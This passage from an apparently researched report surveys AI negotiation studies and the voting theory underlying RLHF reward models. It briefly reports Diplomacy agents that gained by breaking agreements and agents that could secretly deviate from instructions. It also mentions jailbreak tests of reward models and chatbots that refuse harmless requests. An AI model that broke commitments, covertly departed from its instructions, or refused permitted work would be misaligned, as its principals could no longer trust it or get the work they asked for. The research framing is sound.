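| Original dispute | 15% | 1.85 |
| No fighting, and agents respond to the lower cost | 67% | 1.33 |
| No fighting, but agents choose as before | 15% | 2.08 |

Without the instruction, removing the fight makes both owners worse off, because the agents insist much more often.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. If their usual moves would clash, the programs "renegotiate" by switching to an outcome that is better for both. Under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player would want its program to renegotiate far enough to guarantee that player at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient deal. In the example with three deals, this would guarantee A at least 43 and B at least 20, even if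 their initial demands were incompatible.

One objection is that each owner has to trust that the other's agent will follow the instruction, since an agent that secretly insists more often could gain from the softer penalty. This is the same problem as making sure that the code an agent displays is the code it runs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) cites a proposal to address this with commitments that the other side can verify afterwards. Another objection is that there may be many safe improvements, some better for A and others better for B, so the owners would have to bargain over which one to use. Finally, a safe improvement starts from whatever would have happened anyway, so if B would have given in to a threat, B may still have to give in.

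### From Diplomacy to language models

AI agents first showed they could negotiate well with people in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances and can break any promise. Meta's Cicero combined a language model that wrote messages with a planning program that predicted the other players' moves. In 40 anonymous online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average, as Bakhtin and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

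The same year, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied broken promises in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Agents that could make agreements about their moves did better than agents that couldn't, but those that made agreements and then broke them did even better. Most of this advantage disappeared when the others punished any agent that broke an agreement.

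Language models can now bargain without being trained for a specific game. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models as buyers and sellers with private information. Across 9,840 negotiations, they reached a deal 98.9% of the time. Before accounting for delay, these deals captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but the models often took too long to agree, and delay destroyed 21–34% of the value. Negotiations lasted about three rounds on average in the main experiment and about four when delay carried no penalty.

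Negotiations over several issues at once are harder, because each side must give up what matters less to it in return for what matters more. In one example from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer made sense by itself, but the two worked against each other. Agents that had information about their counterpart judged its wishes fairly accurately, but planning trades explicitly didn't clearly make their deals more efficient. When the seller had the information, only the buyer gained.

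Agents also have trouble adapting. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, ran a tournament in a simulated freight market, where carriers negotiate prices with shippers. One carrier agent had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only in isolated negotiations. It beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, the share of its negotiations that led to a match fell from 62% to 16%.

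Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* that, in two kinds of negotiation, no bargaining policy is best against every opponent. For example, an opponent might agree only after hearing one particular message. An agent therefore has to learn about its opponent as it goes. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations with each other, but agents improved when they predicted how the opponent would respond to several possible offers before choosing one.

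A tough bargainer can earn more from each deal but make fewer deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, which Google DeepMind posted in March 2026, compared language models with 216 people and with statistical agents built for the task. The statistical agents made aggressive offers that others often rejected, but they still earned the most. People and language models earned similar amounts, though the language models made more cautious offers.

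In an MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that then carried out over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did well, and aggressive ones reached an impasse more often, according to MIT Sloan. Aggression is probably less risky for an agent that can easily find another partner.

### Who gains from having a stronger model?

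The clearest test with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals people honoured.

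Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price in the market was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

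The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction.

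The researchers could compare prices only for completed deals, so the price differences could be somewhat overstated if Opus also chose better opportunities. The participants were also colleagues trading mostly cheap items. But Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar pattern in simulated sales. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with evenly matched negotiations, and buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. A weak agent can also exceed its budget, as one did when it agreed to buy an iPhone for $900 with a budget of $500.

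Models with a higher general capability ranking are not necessarily better negotiators. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the company that made a model was a better predictor of who gained than the model's capability rank. In *PieArena* (2026), which drew on 167 human negotiation sessions, several models matched or beat business-school students.

On 5 December 2026, Yale University highlighted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement did not identify the models or the best performer, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), so it offers little evidence about who gains.

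An unequal deal can still be efficient, because a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller. Efficiency depends on whether goods reach the people who value them most and whether worthwhile trades happen. Project Deal did not measure efficiency, but it included at least one apparently wasteful trade, in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic's follow-up experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), came closer to an answer. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agent understood their tastes. The agents ordered pairs of books correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They traded well given what they knew, but the market fell short mainly because they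 knew too little about the people they represented.

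## What voting rule is hidden in training on human feedback?

Training on human feedback approximates the Borda rule because it fits one set of scores to the judgements of people who disagree. The rule tends to favour compromises, and adding or removing a losing option can change its winner. Reward models add problems of their own, such as ranking a response below one that everybody likes less. How much this matters in practice depends largely on how much the annotators disagree.

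### From comparisons to Borda scores

The formula that turns score gaps into predicted choices in RLHF is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has one true score and that annotators perceive it with some noise. Training looks for the scores that minimise a loss, which is a total penalty over all the comparisons:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(preferred response) − r(other response)))

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss doesn't depend on who made each comparison, so two annotators who firmly disagree have the same effect as one who can't decide.

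Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree, a reward model trained on their comparisons ranks responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

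The proof has three steps:

1. At the lowest possible loss, a small change to any one response's score makes no difference to the loss.
2. The effect of such a change is proportional to the gap between the response's predicted average win rate and its actual one. At the minimum this gap must be zero, so every response's predicted win rate equals its Borda score.
3. A response's predicted win rate against a fixed pool of responses rises with its own score. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

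### A vote among five annotators

Suppose five annotators rank three responses, A, B and C. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Under the Borda rule, a response gets one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response.

| | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **B** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although A would beat either rival 3 to 2 in a head-to-head vote. An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and the Borda rule doesn't always choose it.

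Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these rankings gives A a score of 0, B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The table compares the model's predictions with the annotators' preferences.

| | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 60% | 42% |
| **A against C** | 60% | 78% |
| **B against C** | 100% | 82% |

The model matches the average win rates, which are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. But it predicts that B usually beats A, when A actually wins most of their comparisons. A model with one score per option cannot reproduce all three pairwise percentages, so the fit matches the averages but is somewhat wrong on each pair.

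The next stage of training can turn this small error into a large one. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by e^(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. This raises B's probability relative to A's by 36% when k is 1, and multiplies it by about 21 when k is 10.

B may be an acceptable choice, since all five rank it first or second, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majority support, which may suit a model that has to serve everyone. Critics reply that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

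The rule can also change when developers collect several judgements of each pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer, as many do. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting the model to these answers produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Response A wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If one annotator ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities of 2 to 1 prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. The group's preferences are inconsistent even though each annotator's are consistent, so any ranking must go against at least one majority.

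Cycles may be common when there are many responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows, if annotators' rankings are independent and random. The same holds under a model in which some responses are more popular than others. But a cycle among mediocre responses may not affect which response ranks first, and real annotators may agree more than these models assume.

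*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in real data, though the "voters" were measures of performance, such as accuracy and running time, and the "candidates" were language models. At least one set of three measures produced a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. This is weak evidence about human feedback, because speed and accuracy conflict more systematically than two people's tastes usually do, and a subject needed only one cycle to be counted among the 51.

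### How duplicates change the outcome

Without C in the five-person vote, A beats B by 3 points to 2. C therefore changed the result, even though it was never close to winning. If C is a slightly clumsier rewording of B, then B won only because the sample included a near-copy that everyone liked a little less.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each phrased in many ways. How many near-copies of each answer appear in the training data depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, and that number can affect the rewards.

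*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turns this concern into a formal requirement. If someone adds a response that is nearly identical to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of the other responses should barely change. The paper shows that standard reward learning fails this requirement.

The proposed repair gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the sample. It treats responses as points in a space where similar ones are close together, and weights each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of the two responses compared.

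For example, suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. The table shows how the average win rates change when the sample includes a paraphrase of C that annotators treat just like the original.

| | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of C | 60% | 57.5% | A |
| Two versions, equal weights | 60% | 63.3% | B |
| Two versions sharing C's weight | 60% | 57.5% | A |

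B does better against C than A does, so B benefits when C appears twice. Splitting C's weight between the two versions restores the original result.

The guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually as the wording changes, so annotators should be almost evenly split between near-copies. The five-person vote violates this assumption because everyone prefers B to its rewording, and halving the weights of B and C would still leave B ahead of A. The repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose may score as almost identical, but a patient's safety depends on the reward model distinguishing them.

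The choice of which pairs to compare affects leaderboards too. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) discusses Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The site ranked models with the same Bradley–Terry fit and showed new and highly ranked models more often, so a model's position could partly reflect which other models it was compared with.

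### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The Borda rule respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail in a real reward model because the model can't set each response's score independently. It has to calculate scores from features of the text so that it can score responses nobody has rated, and changing the weight of one feature changes many scores at once.

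*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. For a broad family of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, the best-fitting linear model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, even when each annotator's own preferences follow a linear formula.

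*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one annotator. In the version below, the annotator's true score for a response is its clarity plus half its detail. The reward model has to learn these two weights from comparisons, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | True score | Learned score |
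|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the model ranks B above C. A differs from B and C mainly in detail, so the model can reduce its loss most by giving detail a weight of almost 1. That leaves only about 0.06 for clarity, which is too little to rank B and C correctly when they are so close.

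Ordinary training has no such explicit limit, but disagreement among annotators can also limit the weights. If some annotators prefer one response and others prefer another, a large score gap in either direction is heavily penalized because it contradicts one group's choices. This keeps the weights small, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences influence them most.

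A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They also proved that unanimity holds for linear models under idealised conditions, where the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Even then, the model could go against a majority. These results show that failures are possible but don't establish that they are common. The linear analysis also keeps the features fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the scores.

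Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem is especially relevant when the "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people. A few principles can easily all favour the same response, while thousands of annotators rarely agree completely. A failure would then give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

### What comparisons leave out

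A comparison records which response somebody prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, yet users prefer the response without the grants in 80% of comparisons.

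Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. They also showed that the learned ranking matches average utility if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently for each. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because a minority cares far more about one response than about the others. Giving less weight to strong preferences can be useful, though, since a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

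Distortion measures how much welfare a method can lose because of missing information. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 5 means people could end up with only a fifth of the utility they might have had.

Gölz and colleagues calculated distortion for RLHF. They measured each person's utility for a response on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that a person prefers x to y with probability

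1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))).

The parameter β describes how reliably people choose the response they value more. When β is low, they often choose the worse response if the difference is small but seldom if it is large, so their error rate indicates how much they care. When β is very high, they almost never make mistakes, so a slight preference looks the same as an overwhelming one. Because this information is lost as annotators become more reliable, the worst case gets worse.

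If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. For RLHF without the penalty for drifting from the original model, distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β.

| β | Correct choices when utilities differ by 0.1 | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty (D²) |
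|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| 50 | 99% | 25.0 | 625 |

The proof that no method can do better than D uses a population with one special response. A small minority gives that response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the majority gives it 0 and every other response a tiny positive utility. If the groups are the right sizes, every pair of responses splits the annotators evenly, so the data look the same whichever response is special. No method can then identify the special response better than chance, even though that response has the highest average utility.

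RLHF can do much worse when it has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Its worst-case distortion then grows at least exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three responses, A, B and C. Nearly everyone loves C, likes A a little and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Almost all the comparisons involve C, and A and B both usually lose to it. The minority's votes can still give B a slightly better record against C than A has, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never produces C and training can't change that, RLHF is left to choose between A and B, and it picks B, which almost nobody wants.

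This example relies on annotators mostly judging a response that the model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared responses come from the original model. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion may have no upper limit. Nash learning, an alternative that doesn't use a single score, achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings.

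### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two famous theorems show that no voting rule has every property people might want. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, applies when a finite group of at least two voters ranks three or more options. Ties are allowed, but each ranking must cover all the options and be consistent, so anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. No rule can turn every possible combination of such rankings into a collective ranking of the same kind while meeting all of these conditions:

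- **Unanimity.** If every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about voting rules that use no chance, pick a single winner for every possible combination of strict rankings, and allow at least three options to win. They showed that if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

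The five-person vote illustrates both theorems. Suppose A's three supporters pretend to rank C second and B last. A still has 6 points, B drops from 7 to 4, and C rises to 5. A now wins, so the Borda rule rewards misreporting. It also violates independence, because the collective order of A and B has reversed even though no annotator changed their reported ranking of A against B.

AI systems could still serve groups of people well despite both theorems. Arrow's theorem means that a developer who wants a collective ranking for every possible set of opinions has to give up at least one of Arrow's other conditions. The Borda rule violates independence, but many people would accept that to avoid a dictator. A rule can avoid this tradeoff if people's preferences follow a restricted pattern, or if the rule also uses information about how much people care. The theorem also matters less when a system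 can give different users different answers, because they don't need to share one ranking.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that manipulation is sometimes possible, but not that annotators can easily find a way to do it. One annotator among thousands has little influence and rarely sees the others' answers. A coordinated group, or a company that supplies many of the annotators, would have a better chance of manipulating the result.

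Allowing chance makes a wider range of honest voting methods possible. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their choice. It never rewards lying, but it can ignore a minority's strong preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that other honest methods exist if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. For example, a system could settle each question by a separate majority vote.

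They also found an idealised version of RLHF in which annotators gain nothing by lying. It requires annotators who answer without error, training questions that match the ones users later ask, and a model that gives each answer as often as the fitted scores predict. If the same mix of annotators also labels every question, the result is equivalent to random dictatorship. This is consistent with the Borda theorem, because the incentive to lie in the five-person vote comes from always choosing the response with the highest score.

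An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that classical guarantees usually cover the worst case and ignore what real data look like. They can therefore understate how well a rule works on realistic preferences, and they can also overstate its reliability, because the rule may fail when conditions change or people start to game it.

### How large are the effects in real data?

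Measurements so far suggest that standard methods rarely overrule a unanimous group but fairly often overrule a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four of these statements. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 elections and fitted linear reward models to features from an existing language model.

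| Fitting method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Their method, which penalises such reversals | 0.44% | 1.72% |

A linear model could satisfy nearly all of these preferences, so the loss probably caused most of the Bradley–Terry model's reversals, rather than the limited features. But the researchers measured reversals in the same elections they used for fitting, so their method's advantage might be smaller on new statements. Training a whole network instead of just the final scoring step might also give different results.

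Welfare losses seem to depend on how divided people are. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of human choices and calculated how much welfare random dictatorship would lose compared with the best possible policy. They measured welfare as the improvement over choosing at random.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
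| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. They were substantial, but far smaller than in the worst case, where random dictatorship can lose almost everything. The figures apply to RLHF only under the idealised conditions above, and the food data came from just 19 people.

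In another test, real preferences were also far from the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group it served worst. This result is for Nash learning, not RLHF, and disagreements about coffee have lower stakes than disagreements about medical or political advice.

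These results suggest that the problem is small on tasks where annotators mostly agree, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that treating disagreement as noise has worked well for such tasks. People may agree closely on whether a summary is accurate, for instance, but not on how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

Annotators can also disagree because their instructions differ, even if their values don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

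| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, because a single score let helpfulness make up for harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. The method did not require data on which instructions each annotator had followed, because a wide range of scores was a sign that the annotators had applied different standards.

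## Are there fairer ways to combine people's preferences, and have they been tried?

Several methods combine people's preferences more fairly than standard RLHF, though each is fair in a different sense and involves a trade-off. Researchers have tested the training methods mostly on small or synthetic problems. They have also run larger trials, with up to several thousand participants, in which AI systems helped people agree on principles or shared statements, and these trials went fairly well.

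### Whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers

Developers have usually hired annotators through online work platforms and pooled their comparisons without choosing a voting rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use results from social choice theory to decide deliberately whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make AI systems fairer, catch problems that a narrow group would miss and win broader acceptance.

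A developer can't ask everyone a system affects, so it has to select a smaller group. It could choose a group that matches the population, as citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Its questions should be easy to answer, informative about people's values and usable in training. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be easy and produce usable data, but it wouldn't show what they value. Written comments are informative but harder to train on.

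The rule for combining the answers can also decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which accepts majority preferences from the largest majority to the smallest and skips any that would create a cycle, picks B. All three rules count every voter equally, so treating voters equally isn't enough to determine which option should win.

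Developers could use a voting rule in several ways. They could have several people rank the same responses and train the reward model on the combined ranking. They could also train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then combine the predicted ratings of a simulated population. A system could also hold a simulated vote each time a user asks a question. Simulated votes can cover far more questions than people could judge, but their fairness is limited by the accuracy of the predictions.

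### Choosing by lottery

If a group's preferences form a cycle, then whichever option wins, a majority prefers a different one. A maximal lottery instead gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery more than half the time. It is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an option and a random person chooses between them. If one option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote (a Condorcet winner), it gets all the probability.

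Take three equal groups with the cyclic preferences from the previous section, so that two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Suppose a model answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. A rival that always answers C would then win with probability

½ × ⅔ + ¼ × ⅓ + ¼ × ½ ≈ 54%,

where the last term counts identical answers as a coin toss. If the model gives each answer a third of the time, every rival wins exactly half the time, so one third each is the maximal lottery.

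Small changes in this population change the lottery only slightly. If the group that ranks A first grows to 34% and the other two shrink to 33% each, the probabilities become 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C. RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the original model would produce A every time, because A now has a slightly higher Borda score. In the vote among 23 people, the maximal lottery gives A about 27%, B 64% and C 9%, so C, the Borda winner, is the least likely answer.

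*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a training method for language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates how likely a random person is to prefer one response to another. The preference model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. During training, the language model and an opponent answer the same prompt, and the language model's reward is the estimated probability that people prefer its answer. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the language model's current and original policies, which helps training settle at the equilibrium.

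Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery in the ideal case. They also tested a related method on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained the model on 2,048 comparisons by simulated people, then asked it to name a favourite colour. When the simulated people's preferences formed a cycle, the new method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green. With the preferences from the previous section's five-person vote, the new method chose the majority's favourite, while RLHF chose the compromise until the researchers removed the losing third option. These results confirm the theory, but the test used one question with three one-word answers, which is much simpler than normal chatbot use.

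### Why Nash learning has a better welfare guarantee

As the previous section noted, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case distortion when each person makes one comparison, and RLHF can do much worse. The proof by Gölz and colleagues compares the Nash policy with the best policy. Let W and W* be their average utilities, and let u and v be one person's utilities for a response from each. The person's margin is the probability of preferring the Nash response minus the probability of preferring the other. At β = 5, for example:

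1. The margin is never more than about 2.5u − 0.99v, for any utilities between 0 and 1.
2. Averaged over people and responses, the margin is therefore at most 2.5W − 0.99W*.
3. No policy beats the Nash policy on average, so this margin is at least 0.
4. It follows that W is at least 39% of W*, which is a distortion of about 2.5.

RLHF fails at the third step. The Borda winner does well against a typical response, but it may lose to the best one.

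### Objections to lotteries

One objection is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. This seems harmless if they ask for a favourite colour, but worse if they ask for medical advice. Conitzer and colleagues reply that language models already answer with some randomness, and that giving the same answer to a controversial question every time would always leave out the same considerations.

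Randomising also doesn't guarantee minorities a share of the answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, Nash learning gives that answer every time. Even in a cycle, the probabilities needn't match the groups' sizes. If A's supporters in the cycle above were 40% of the population and the other two groups 30% each, A and C would each be chosen 40% of the time and B only 20%, although B and C are each the favourite of 30% of people.

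Exact copies of a response don't change how a maximal lottery divides probability among the different answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that even extremely close copies can. For example, if 50.1% of people prefer B to A, the lottery always chooses B. If someone then adds a light rewording of A that 50.1% prefer to B and most prefer to A, the rewording is a Condorcet winner, so the lottery always chooses it instead of B.

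Other voting rules have the same weakness. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) studied three rules that are unaffected by exact copies of a candidate: instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule. With four or more candidates, near-copies can still change the winner under all three, however close the copies are. The rules did better on data from Scottish local elections, jury-style deliberations and figure-skating competitions. The closer two candidates were to being copies, the less often removing one changed the winner.

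A developer could also use a lottery to choose between whole versions of a model. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) gives the example of a strict chatbot that answers 0.2% of risky prompts harmfully and refuses 12% of harmless requests, and a lenient one with rates of 1% and 2%. If one stakeholder accepts at most 0.5% harmful answers, the strict version must run at least 62.5% of the time. If another accepts at most 5% wrongful refusals, the strict version can run at most 30% of the time. No lottery satisfies both, so the developer has to decide whose limit to break.

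### Protecting minorities

Max-min methods choose the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) inferred several groups from the preference comparisons, fitted a reward model to each, and then trained one policy on this goal. The paper reports that this raised minority groups' win rates by more than 33% over ordinary RLHF, without making the majority's results worse.

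The majority won't always do so well under the max-min rule. Suppose one answer is worth 10 points to a 90% majority and 2 to everyone else, and another is worth 6 to the majority and 3 to the minority. The rule picks the second answer, which gives the minority one more point but lowers the average from 9.2 to 5.7. It also requires comparing utilities between groups, so a group that gives everything low ratings could seem worse off than it is. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a less extreme option, which is to maximise average welfare while limiting how much any group can lose.

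Such methods need more information than a single comparison per person provides. If people split evenly between two answers, they could all be indifferent, or each half could love one answer and hate the other. Halpern and colleagues explain that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, under some assumptions about how preferences vary.

Kim and colleagues instead try to give each group's favourite answer a probability close to the group's share of the population. Their method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. Comparisons between pairs of answers limit the possible shares: if only 30% of people prefer A to B, at most 30% can have A as their favourite. But these limits don't always determine the shares. If half the population ranks A over B over C and the other half has the reverse order, every comparison is a tie and B is nobody's favourite.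 If half ranks B over A over C and the other half has the reverse order, every comparison is still a tie, but B is the favourite of half the population.

Proportional methods consider only favourites, so they may often choose an answer that most people strongly dislike over a compromise that everyone finds acceptable. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that shifts the policy towards the Condorcet winner, but the further it shifts, the less proportional people's influence becomes.

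Much of the conflict disappears if people can get different answers. Suppose half of users value only answer A and the other half only answer B. Any fixed lottery satisfies people half the time on average, while a system with access to each user's type can satisfy everyone. Brodkey and colleagues designed a version of Nash learning that uses information about users' groups. It gives every group on a list the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when groups overlap. In their coffee experiment, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The system needs each user's group memberships when it answers, the developer has to list the groups in advance, and small groups need more data.

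Developers could go further and train several models, then let users choose one or show them several answers. This keeps minority views available but can reinforce what people already believe. It also fails when a decision has to apply to everyone. For example, a government can't easily use two systems with opposite rules for who qualifies for the same benefit. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems with different goals may conflict.

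### A constitution written by the public

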